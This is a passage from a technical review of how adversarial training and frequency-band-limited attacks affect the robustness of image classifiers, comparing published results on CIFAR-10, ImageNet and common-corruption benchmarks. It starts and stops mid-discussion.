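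They then attacked each network with PGD perturbations confined to one of 64 frequencies at a time, and afterwards with wider bands and a masked version of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful than low-frequency attacks against the ordinary network, but less successful against the adversarially trained network. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training left the relative strength of attacks at different frequencies much the same and raised accuracy under attack across the spectrum.

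The CIFAR-10 results of the two studies are compatible. Sharma and colleagues compared low-frequency attacks with unrestricted ones, while Maiya and colleagues compared them with high-frequency ones. A low-frequency attack can be weaker than an unrestricted attack but stronger than a high-frequency attack of the same size.

On ImageNet, one study found almost no protection at low frequencies in some comparisons, but the other found protection everywhere. The studies used different training methods, and their attack budgets differed by a factor of four. Neither study varied only one of these, but the training method is a likely cause because ensemble adversarial training was weak against the unrestricted ten-step attack. "Free" training at least computes its perturbations against the model it is training.

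To see why the weak band depends on the dataset, Maiya and colleagues measured what they call perturbation gradients. They took the network's highest class score $y_{\max}$, differentiated it with respect to the perturbation $\delta$, and applied the DCT:

$$D\left(\frac{\partial y_{\max}}{\partial \delta}\right)$$

A large coefficient means a small change at that frequency would alter the score a lot. They averaged these spectra over each validation set while PGD attacked the network. This measure is close to the restricted gradient norm in the previous section, except that it uses the class score instead of the loss.

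In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was strongest towards high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted it towards low frequencies. In ordinary TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks, the gradient was already concentrated at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further. Earlier researchers had inferred from CIFAR-10 that adversarial training shifts a model's vulnerability from high to low frequencies, but Maiya and colleagues argue that this isn't a general effect.

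They saw the same differences between datasets with VGG-16, an older type of network. They also retrained on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images to check whether image size caused the differences, and concluded that it did not. This counts against Sharma and colleagues' explanation for CIFAR-10.

Maiya and colleagues adjusted the contrast of each spectrum by histogram equalisation, so the spectra show where the gradient is relatively strong, not how strong it is. If adversarial training reduced the gradient at every frequency but reduced it least at low ones, the spectra would show a shift towards low frequencies even though the network had become less sensitive overall. This seems to have happened on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack improved across the spectrum while the gradient became more concentrated.

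### Keeping the band and the size fixed

The phrase "a low-frequency attack with a budget of 8/255" is less precise than it sounds, because the sign step in L-infinity PGD moves some energy out of the band. To see how much, suppose that the masked gradient is a single smooth wave. Taking signs turns it into a square wave, which is a sum of many waves:

$$\mathrm{sgn}(\cos t) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\cos t - \frac{\cos 3t}{3} + \frac{\cos 5t}{5} - \cdots\right)$$

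About 81% of the energy ($8/\pi^2$) stays at the original frequency. Another 9% goes to three times that frequency, and the rest to higher multiples.

Energy can also leak into lower frequencies. A wave with 0.3 cycles per pixel has a third harmonic at 0.9 cycles per pixel, which is too high for the pixel grid to represent. Sampled once per pixel, this harmonic looks the same as a wave with 0.1 cycles per pixel. An attack that is nominally confined to high frequencies can therefore contain some low-frequency energy.

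The leaked energy probably does less damage than the same amount inside the band, because its pattern comes from the signs of the gradient within the band and nothing aligns it with the gradient at the frequencies it leaks into. It still makes comparisons between bands less precise, and a leak into a band where the network is very sensitive could matter.

Sharma and colleagues also applied the mask to the finished perturbation, which removes energy that leaked outside the band. But this can push some pixels over the L-infinity limit, and clipping them back reintroduces some out-of-band energy.

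An attack can also limit the change to each DCT coefficient instead of each pixel value. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (Liao, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of attack on networks without adversarial training. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-18 classified 80.2% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57.6% when PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.003, and to zero when PGD could change each DCT coefficient by up to 0.003.

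The two perturbations weren't the same size, so that result doesn't by itself show an extreme weakness to frequency-based attacks. Changes to many coefficients can add up at one pixel, and Liao and colleagues report pixel changes of up to 0.122, about 40 times the limit in the pixel attack. The exact ratio depends on the transform's scaling, so a limit on coefficients means little until it is converted back to pixels.

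### How the data shape the weak band

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar view about datasets by a different route. They trained networks without adversarial examples but added a penalty when the output for an image differed from the output for a filtered copy of it:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_1 \|f(x)-f(x^{\mathrm{low}})\|_2^2 + \lambda_2 \|f(x)-f(x^{\mathrm{high}})\|_2^2$$

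Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ gives the network's class scores, and $x^{\mathrm{low}}$ and $x^{\mathrm{high}}$ are copies of the image that contain only its low and only its high frequencies, respectively. The first penalty encourages the network to base its answer on low frequencies.

The low-frequency penalty did not help on every dataset, which suggests that adversarial weakness doesn't come simply from relying on high frequencies. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the penalty gave a robust accuracy of up to 41% under ordinary L-infinity PGD with a budget of 0.03, but on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet it gave 0%. Using both penalties together raised the best results to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on the ImageNet version.

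Bernhard and colleagues link the difference to which frequencies carry useful information in the images. The information that identifies a house number in SVHN lies mostly at low frequencies, and an ordinary SVHN network is already insensitive to high-frequency noise. In CIFAR-10, useful information is spread over the spectrum.

They also computed perturbations against a CIFAR-10 network trained only on low-frequency versions of the images. These perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, whereas those for an ordinary network were spread fairly evenly across frequencies. Training without high-frequency information therefore changed the frequencies of the network's adversarial perturbations but did not eliminate them.

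The penalties also helped when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding the high-frequency penalty raised robust accuracy from 55% to 60%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 84%. On SVHN, adding both penalties raised robust accuracy from 54% to 66%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. All these tests used unrestricted PGD, so they don't show in which frequency band robustness improved. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that the high-frequency penalty helps because adversarial training has already biased the network towards low frequencies, a bias that *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) also reports.

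### Evidence from newer models

Later analyses mostly support the idea that both the dataset and the training affect which band is weak. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined the spectra of PGD perturbations against vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. An ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than the ordinary CIFAR-10 model did, as Maiya and colleagues would predict, but it still relied more on middle frequencies than the adversarially trained transformer did. Each spectrum was scaled to run from 0 to 1, so these results, too, show how sensitivity is distributed across frequencies but not its total size.

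*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered finished adversarial examples to find which frequencies caused the errors. These were the low and middle frequencies for adversarially trained networks, and the middle and high frequencies for ordinary ones. Filtering is a milder test than a masked attack because it removes the part of the perturbation outside the band, whereas a masked attack can use the full allowed size inside it. Filtering can therefore underestimate how vulnerable a network is in that band. *The Shape of Events* (2026) studies robustness with band-limited random noise, which is a milder test still.

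For PGD-type training, the masked attacks of 2019 and 2021 remain the more direct evidence. They suggest that this training protects against band-limited attacks within its budget, but unevenly, with the weakest protection at low frequencies on CIFAR-10. The earlier finding of almost no protection applies to the ImageNet defences of 2017. It is uncertain how well the 2021 results describe the strongest robust models of 2026, because they come mainly from ResNet-18, a small network by current standards.

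Without adversarial training, recent models can be vulnerable in every band. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, on 400 multiple-choice questions about images, using L-infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255. For the band-limited attacks, they filtered the perturbation after each sign step and then clipped it to the budget.

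The attack succeeded on 81% of questions without a mask, 79% when limited to low frequencies and 82% when limited to high frequencies. These rates appear to include questions the model already answered wrongly, since it answers only about 62% of the full benchmark correctly and each attack changed about 95% of its answers.

Wani and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the model is sensitive across frequencies. It shows that neither band is safe at this budget, but it can't establish that the model is equally sensitive to both. With 400 questions, a gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance, and all three attacks already changed nearly every answer. A difference between the bands might appear only at a smaller budget, where some of the attacks begin to fail.

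## Which frequencies does a model rely on after adversarial training?

One explanation for the weakness at low frequencies is that adversarial training changes which parts of an image a network uses. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper) describes how this might happen. Ordinary convolutional networks classify largely by texture, which is local detail at middle and high frequencies, so slight changes at those frequencies can fool them. Training on such changes makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on overall shape, which needs low frequencies. If this is right, an adversarially trained network should resist high-frequency perturbations best and low-frequency ones worst.

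Adversarial training shifts networks from texture towards shape. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an elephant with a lion's texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape's class for 17% of the images. Adversarial training raised this to 44% with an L2 budget of 3 and to 43% with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, while people scored 78%.

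In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) cut CIFAR-10 images into four squares and shuffled them, which breaks up the overall shape but preserves local texture. An ordinary network lost 28 percentage points of accuracy, and an adversarially trained one lost 36.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about frequency. A shape needs low frequencies, but its sharp outline also contains high ones.

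### Measuring reliance

To "rely on" a frequency band can mean that a network needs the information in it, or that the network's output changes when someone alters the band. A network that needs no information from a band may still be easily fooled by perturbations in it.

Researchers can test which frequencies a network needs by removing some from the test images and measuring its accuracy on what remains. However, filtered images look unlike the training images, so accuracy can fall even when they still contain enough information to classify them. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues removed everything above 10 cycles per image from ImageNet photographs. An ordinary network classified 4.6% of the filtered images correctly, compared with 52% for a network trained on such images.

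In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) learned a frequency filter for a trained network. They froze the network, multiplied each Fourier coefficient of its input by an adjustable weight, and shrank the weights as far as possible without changing the network's loss. In a small test with five ImageNet classes, adversarial training shifted the remaining weights towards low frequencies. The size of the shift depended on orientation, so a single number for "low frequency" can't fully describe it.

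The gradient shows how strongly the loss responds to small changes in each band. Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradient over the colour channels and take its Fourier transform $F$. They prove that, with the right scaling, $F$ is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. Their measure, Fourier sensitivity, is the share of the gradient's energy at each distance $k$ from zero frequency:

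$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2}$$

Here $r(u,v)$ is the distance of a coefficient from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. Summing $P_k$ over a band gives approximately the share $s$ from earlier, which determines how much damage a small perturbation limited to that band can do. Like the earlier gradient spectra, $P_k$ measures only how sensitivity is distributed, not its total size.

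This measure gives more weight to higher frequencies, because the number of coefficients in a ring of radius $k$ is roughly proportional to $k$. If the gradient were equally strong at every coefficient, $P_k$ would increase steadily until the rings reached the edge of the spectrum. A peak at low frequencies is therefore clear evidence that the gradient is concentrated there. Krishnamachari and colleagues found such a peak in adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, including several architectures on ImageNet.

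In masking-noise tests, researchers add random noise to one frequency band and increase it until accuracy falls to a set level. This measures the effect of larger disturbances than the gradient does, but random noise is a milder test than an attack.

### Where the measures disagree

On CIFAR-10, filtering and gradients both indicate that adversarial training favours low frequencies, but on ImageNet their results conflict. Krishnamachari and colleagues report these accuracies for ResNet-50 on low-pass images, which keep only frequencies within a given radius. Their ImageNet images came from 25 of the 1,000 classes.

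| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unfiltered | 94.9% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 5 | 18.6% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet subset, unfiltered | 84.6% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet subset, radius 20 | 54.2% | 54.3% |

Adversarial training more than tripled accuracy on the blurred CIFAR-10 images but barely changed it on the blurred ImageNet images. This may be because the ImageNet training was milder. Its L2 budget was larger (3, compared with 1 for CIFAR-10), but ImageNet images contain many more values. Spread over all of them, the budget allows a typical change of 0.008 per value, compared with 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

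Gavrikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained on all of ImageNet. With L2 training, ResNet-50's accuracy on low-pass images rose only from 39% to 40%, while its accuracy on high-pass images, which keep only fine detail, fell from 34% to 26%. L-infinity training reduced the accuracy of the transformer XCiT-S12 from 47% to 40% on low-pass images and from 70% to 37% on high-pass ones. On ImageNet, adversarial training reduces a network's ability to use fine detail, but there is little sign that it improves the use of coarse content.

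In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used masking noise to compare how well 14 people and 76 networks sorted photographs into 16 categories. They used grey ImageNet photographs at 20% of their original contrast and added noise in seven bands, each one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). For each band, they found the noise level that reduced accuracy to 50%, and then fitted a bell curve to the results. They call the range of frequencies under this curve the observer's channel.

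The human channel was one octave wide, at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore still caused the networks to make mistakes.

Adversarial training made the channel wider. Subramanian and colleagues compared copies of ResNet-50 trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. The more robust networks tended to have wider channels and to tolerate less noise at their most sensitive frequency. The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. But the network trained with a budget of 1 had the widest channel, so the channel doesn't keep widening as the budget grows.

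The octave scale explains part of the apparent contradiction between a wide channel and a gradient concentrated at low frequencies. The bands from 1.75 to 3.5 and from 56 to 112 cycles per image each count as one octave, but the higher band contains about a thousand times as many Fourier coefficients. A channel can therefore gain an octave at the low end by adding very few frequencies.

The low contrast of the images may also have widened the measured channel. Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks do poorly on images with altered contrast. If a network is barely above 50% accuracy before noise is added, a little noise in any band will push it below the threshold, which is enough to make the fitted curve wide.

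### Low-frequency reliance without robustness

Where adversarially trained networks do rely on low frequencies, this might be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. Huang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) by training ResNet-18 on images with the high frequencies removed. They kept the central 16 by 16 of 32 by 32 Fourier coefficients for CIFAR-10, and the central 32 by 32 of 64 by 64 for TinyImageNet. They then compared these low-pass networks with ordinary and adversarially trained ones. The last column shows accuracy on unfiltered images under 20-step PGD.

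| Dataset and training | Half-width block kept | Unfiltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 46.7% | 94.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, low-pass images | 91.5% | 92.0% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 78.6% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary | 18.4% | 60.5% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet, low-pass images | 56.8% | 55.8% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarial | 32.2% | 46.6% | 23.3% |

The low-pass networks were about as accurate with or without high frequencies, but had essentially no resistance to PGD attacks. The contrast was clearest on TinyImageNet, where the adversarially trained network lost nearly a third of its accuracy when the filter removed high frequencies. It therefore relied on them more than the low-pass network did, yet it was the only robust network.

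With only 8 by 8 coefficients left, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still classified 58% of images correctly, compared with 45% for the low-pass network. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robust information lies at these very low frequencies. If so, the cutoff of 16 by 16 coefficients may have been too high to make the low-pass network robust. But Zhang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with many different cutoffs, down to a single cycle per image, and none was robust either.

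The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on low frequencies were easier to fool with low-frequency perturbations than an ordinary network was. Against PGD limited to frequencies up to 10 cycles per image, the ordinary network kept 31% accuracy, while a network trained only on those frequencies kept 0.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ordinary network could also use higher frequencies, which the attack largely did not change.

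Attacks also worked at frequencies absent from the training images. A network trained only on frequencies up to 45 cycles per image classified 71% of such images correctly, but 0.8% under an attack limited to frequencies above 45. Training without those higher frequencies had not taught the network to ignore them. Adversarial training does include high-frequency perturbations, so any protection against them probably comes from training on them, and not simply from neglecting fine detail.

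One likely reason adversarial training favours low frequencies is that natural images vary most there. If two classes differ by 10 units in one low-frequency coefficient and by 0.5 in one high-frequency coefficient, an attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can erase only the high-frequency difference, so a network trained against this attacker has to use the low-frequency one. But low frequencies also contain small differences, and a network trained normally on blurred images will use these if they help predict the label. On this account, robustness depends on using differences that are large compared with the attacker's budget, many of which happen to be at low frequencies.

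### When low and high frequencies conflict

Zhang and colleagues also examined networks whose answers changed as the images gained higher frequencies. With only low frequencies, the networks labeled images from several of ImageNet's similar spider classes as the same species. With higher frequencies added, the networks moved to the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when low-frequency and high-frequency information conflict, the high frequencies usually determine the answer.

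They propose that this also helps attacks succeed. They attacked images that networks could classify from very low frequencies alone, then low-pass filtered the attacked images. The networks often still classified the filtered images correctly, but the disturbed high frequencies in the full images led them to wrong answers. This happened even when the attack itself was limited to low frequencies.

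The first part of that result is weaker than it looks. A low-pass filter removes an attack confined to high frequencies, so a correct answer after filtering is little evidence of robustness. The filter leaves a low-frequency attack in place, but the attacker optimised it against the full image, and one optimised against the filtered image might have succeeded too.

All of these networks had ordinary or filtered training, so the experiment doesn't show what adversarial training does to the conflict. But it suggests that adversarial training could help by making networks less sensitive to high frequencies, which may otherwise override a correct answer from low frequencies. Gavrikov and colleagues consider such a shift away from high frequencies necessary for robustness, which is compatible with the finding that it isn't sufficient.

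### Networks guided by brain activity

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether frequency reliance explains robustness in networks that had no adversarial training. They studied seven ResNet-18 networks trained to classify images while also matching recordings of human brain activity, each from a different region of the visual system. Four control networks had no brain data, random signals, or recordings paired with the wrong images. The networks guided by later stages of visual processing were more robust than the rest.

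The researchers attacked every network with L-infinity PGD and measured what share of each perturbation's energy fell in each of six bands. They then compared changes in these shares, relative to the network with no guidance, with gains in robustness. Four bands showed a significant rank correlation across the other ten networks:

| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|
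| below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The strongest correlation, 0.98, was in the band that Subramanian and colleagues had identified as the human channel. They had proposed that making a network's channel narrower and more like the human one might improve robustness. The correlation supports this less strongly than its size suggests, because there were only ten networks and the shares always add up to 100%, so a rise in one band forces a fall in others.

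Shao and colleagues then changed the networks' frequency reliance directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept the phases in a chosen frequency band and scrambled the phases of all other frequencies. This preserves the strength of every frequency but destroys the spatial structure carried by those outside the band, so a network can learn useful structure from these images only within the band. They trained five copies of each network and tested them at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

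Steering the networks towards the human channel made them less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness more. Steering them towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or slightly improved it. Steering them towards both came closest to the pattern in the brain-guided networks, but also reduced robustness. The low-frequency networks had shifted much further towards low frequencies than the brain-guided ones, but gained less robustness.

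The reverse experiment scrambled only the chosen band. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, and scrambling the band below 3.5 cycles per image reduced it more. Low-frequency information therefore seems to contribute to robustness, but frequency reliance can't account for most of the benefit of brain guidance. Shao and colleagues think this reliance is mainly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations.

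This result comes from one small architecture on 50 ImageNet classes, and changing the training images is only one way to change which frequencies a model relies on. Shao and colleagues note that earlier researchers improved robustness by placing a fixed low-pass layer in front of a network. Such a layer also changes the gradients that an attacker uses, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker attack.

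### What the mechanism predicts for each band

The mechanism predicts that an adversarially trained network will be weaker against small low-frequency perturbations than against small perturbations in other bands. The gradient spectra and the masked attacks on CIFAR-10 support this. However, the network isn't necessarily weaker at low frequencies than an ordinary one. Huang and colleagues tested sensitivity to one frequency at a time and found that adversarially trained networks were less sensitive than ordinary ones at most frequencies.

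Models trained without adversarial training can also be weak at low frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports that the low and middle frequencies of adversarial examples accounted for much of the attack's effect on vision transformers with ordinary training.

The predicted resistance to high-frequency perturbations holds much better for CIFAR-10 than for larger images. Huang and colleagues found that the high-frequency part of a perturbation still somewhat harmed the adversarially trained TinyImageNet network, which also relied on high frequencies for part of its accuracy.

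The mechanism makes no clear prediction for middle frequencies. It would suggest intermediate resistance if reliance simply shifted from high to low frequencies, but in the brain-guided networks the correlations changed sign more than once between the lowest and highest bands. The meaning of "middle", like that of "low", also depends on the dataset, because the highest horizontal or vertical frequency is 16 cycles per image in CIFAR-10 and 112 in ImageNet.

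These measurements don't cover some of the simplest structured perturbations. Fourier sensitivity leaves out the zero frequency, so it can't be used to predict the effect of brightening a whole image. It also averages the colour channels first, so it can miss a tint that raises red and lowers blue by the same amount.

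## Does adversarial training help against fog, blur, noise and low contrast?

If adversarially trained networks depend more on low frequencies, they should perform well under common corruptions that damage fine detail, such as noise and blur, and badly under ones that alter the broad pattern of an image, such as fog. No attacker optimises these corruptions, so accuracy on them measures average-case robustness.

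### The corruption benchmarks

Most researchers measure average-case robustness with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. Both consist of ordinary test images with computer-generated corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, list 15 main corruptions, each at five levels of severity:

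- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- Weather: snow, frost and fog
- Digital: brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of these corruptions change an image far more than the perturbations usually used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the standard L2 budget is 0.5, but fog changes an image by an average L2 distance of 2.8 at the mildest level and 10.2 at the most severe. Gaussian noise ranges from 2.2 to 5.3. Only the mildest defocus blur, at 0.43, is within the budget on average. Any protection that adversarial training gives against the rest must therefore generalize from the smaller perturbations used in training.

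Yin and colleagues classified each corruption by the frequencies in the difference between the corrupted image and the original. They found that fog and contrast changes are mainly low-frequency. By the same measure, many blurs are high-frequency because they remove fine detail, even though the blurred image contains mainly low frequencies. A network that makes little use of fine detail should lose little accuracy when blur removes it.

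Contrast is less purely low-frequency than the label suggests. Lowering the contrast of an image $x$ moves every pixel value towards the image's mean $m$:

$$C(x) = m + a(x-m), \qquad 0<a<1$$

Lowering contrast changes the image by $-(1-a)(x-m)$, which has a spectrum of the same shape as the image's, apart from the mean. The change is mostly low-frequency because natural images are. But every nonzero frequency is scaled by the same factor $a$, so fine detail weakens in the same proportion as coarse shapes.

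### The Fourier heat map

Real corruptions mix many frequencies, so Yin and colleagues also tested one frequency at a time. They built a wave pattern $U_{i,j}$ of L2 norm 1 whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at the frequency $(i,j)$ and its mirror image. They then added it to each colour channel of a test image $X$:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $v$ sets the size of the perturbation and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. Repeating the test at every frequency produces a Fourier heat map, in which each point is the error rate over many images perturbed at one frequency.

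On CIFAR-10, with $v=4$, a network with ordinary training made many errors when images were perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. The same network trained adversarially, or with Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, was much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest.

Random noise confined to a frequency band gave a clearer result. With noise of L2 norm 8 in a three-by-three block of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks. With high-frequency noise, both did far better than the ordinary network.

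These are average-case tests, because the waves and the noise aren't fitted to the image or the network. An attacker could still use a heat map to pick the most damaging wave. On ImageNet, certain waves of norm 24 reduced accuracy to below 10% while the content of the images stayed recognisable.

### Accuracy by corruption

Yin and colleagues then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the five severities.

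| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
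| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on noise and most blurs, but reduced it by 17 percentage points on fog. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of this drop. Compared with each network's own clean accuracy, fog lowered accuracy by 6 points for the ordinary network and 15 for the adversarially trained one.

The results for low contrast are less clear. The adversarially trained network was 5 points less accurate than the ordinary one on low-contrast images, but it was already 9 points behind on clean images, so low contrast reduced its accuracy less. The gap was much larger in earlier work by Ford and others, cited by Yin and colleagues, where adversarial training cut accuracy at the most severe contrast level from 85.7% to 55.3%.

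Brightness doesn't fit a simple rule about low frequencies. Brightening an image changes mainly the lowest frequencies, and at the benchmark's highest severity it changes the image more than fog does, measured by L2 norm. Yet the adversarially trained network lost only 0.2 points on brightness. Brightening shifts the whole image evenly, which preserves differences between neighbouring regions, whereas fog adds uneven patches and hides some of those differences.

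Whether adversarial training appears to help overall also depends on the summary score. Average accuracy rose from 77% to 81% with adversarial training, but mean corruption error, another common score where lower is better, rose from 100 to 108. This score is the average, across corruptions, of the network's error rate divided by the ordinary network's. It therefore gives heavy weight to losses on corruptions that the ordinary network handles well, such as fog, where the error rate rose from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7.

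Frequency reliance alone can produce a similar pattern. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a low-pass filter in front of it, and no adversarial training, accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 89%, while accuracy on fog fell from 90% to 82% and on contrast from 82% to 69%. Their ImageNet-C comparison had no adversarially trained network, but it showed the effect of filters in both directions:

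| ImageNet-C corruption | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | Gaussian noise augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 35.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% | 52.9% |
| Shot noise | 42.9% | 48.9% | 38.4% | 68.2% |

Removing the lowest frequencies made the network better on fog and contrast but worse on noise and blur. Removing high frequencies had the opposite effect.

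### Training on fog-like noise

If a network does badly on fog because it is sensitive to low frequencies, training it on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", a random sum of waves in which each wave has the same typical strength as in real benchmark fog:

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Training on images with fog noise lowered accuracy on fog at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the mildest level and from 74% to 46% at the most severe. The Fourier heat map showed that the network had become more robust to separate low-frequency waves, but this didn't carry over to fog, which is made mostly of such waves.

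Fog noise has the same strength at each frequency as real fog, but its waves don't line up in the way that gives fog its patches. The noise is also unrelated to the image, whereas fog can change a pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original brightness. Yin and colleagues suggest another reason. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies and lose little useful information, but it would lose much of what it needs if it ignored low frequencies. The experiment used random noise, so adversarial training on low-frequency perturbations might have a different effect.

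Training on more varied images worked much better than adversarial training. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy to 95% on fog and from 82% to 95% on contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes. Its average accuracy across all corruptions was 86%.

### Smaller training budgets

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that ordinary L-infinity adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues replied that earlier researchers had used publicly available robust networks without adjusting the maximum perturbation size used in training. A size that suits a test against attackers may be too large for common corruptions, because it reduces accuracy on clean images too much.

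On CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 networks had an average accuracy of 74.6% with ordinary training. Adversarial training with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%. The best L2 budget tested, 0.1, gave 83.4%, though accuracy on clean images was 93.6%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. A larger network improved by a similar amount with adversarial training, from 75.6% to 85.5%.

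The researchers chose these budgets using accuracy on the test corruptions, which could exaggerate the gains. When they used four other corruptions instead, the best L2 budget was the same.

On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only slightly, from 47.5% to 48.4% with L2 training and to 47.7% with L-infinity training. The claim that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget is a strong baseline therefore rests mainly on the CIFAR-10 results.

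Even on CIFAR-10, a smaller budget reduces the fog and contrast penalties without removing them. Kireev and colleagues report these accuracies for L2 training:

| L2 training budget | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 88.5% | 76.4% | 93.3% | 47.1% | 56.6% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 86.7% | 72.3% | 93.2% | 59.6% | 62.7% | 78.2% |
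| 0.1 | 77.5% | 63.5% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 77.2% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.5% | 50.5% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 44.0% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 76.7% | 73.7% |

Accuracy on fog and contrast fell even at the smallest budget, one-fiftieth of the usual L2 budget, and kept falling as the budget grew. Average accuracy peaked at a budget of 0.1 because a gain of 36 points on Gaussian noise and large gains on glass blur and other high-frequency corruptions outweighed losses of 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast. Category averages can also hide these losses, as in the weather category, where gains on snow and frost offset nearly all of the loss on fog.

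The results in the contrast column may have little to do with frequency. Robust networks may rely on differences in the image that are too large for an attacker to erase. Lowering the contrast shrinks every difference, so fewer would stay large enough. Networks trained with a larger budget would then fail at milder losses of contrast, which matches the steady decline in the table.

AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, largely avoided the fog penalty. It trains on both clean and adversarial images but gives each kind its own normalisation layers, and at test time it uses only the normalisation layers for clean images. Its accuracy was 88.2% on fog, 68.6% on contrast and 82.9% on average. However, AdvProp is designed to improve accuracy on clean and corrupted images, not to resist attacks.

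### Why a tiny budget helps against large noise

It may seem odd that training within an L2 distance of 0.1 protects against noise 20 to 50 times as long. The reason is that random noise mostly points in directions that don't matter to the network. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance $\rho$ from an image, and that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ at each of the $d$ pixel values. The noise has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but only its component towards the boundary counts, and the probability of crossing is

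$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(-\rho/\sigma)$$

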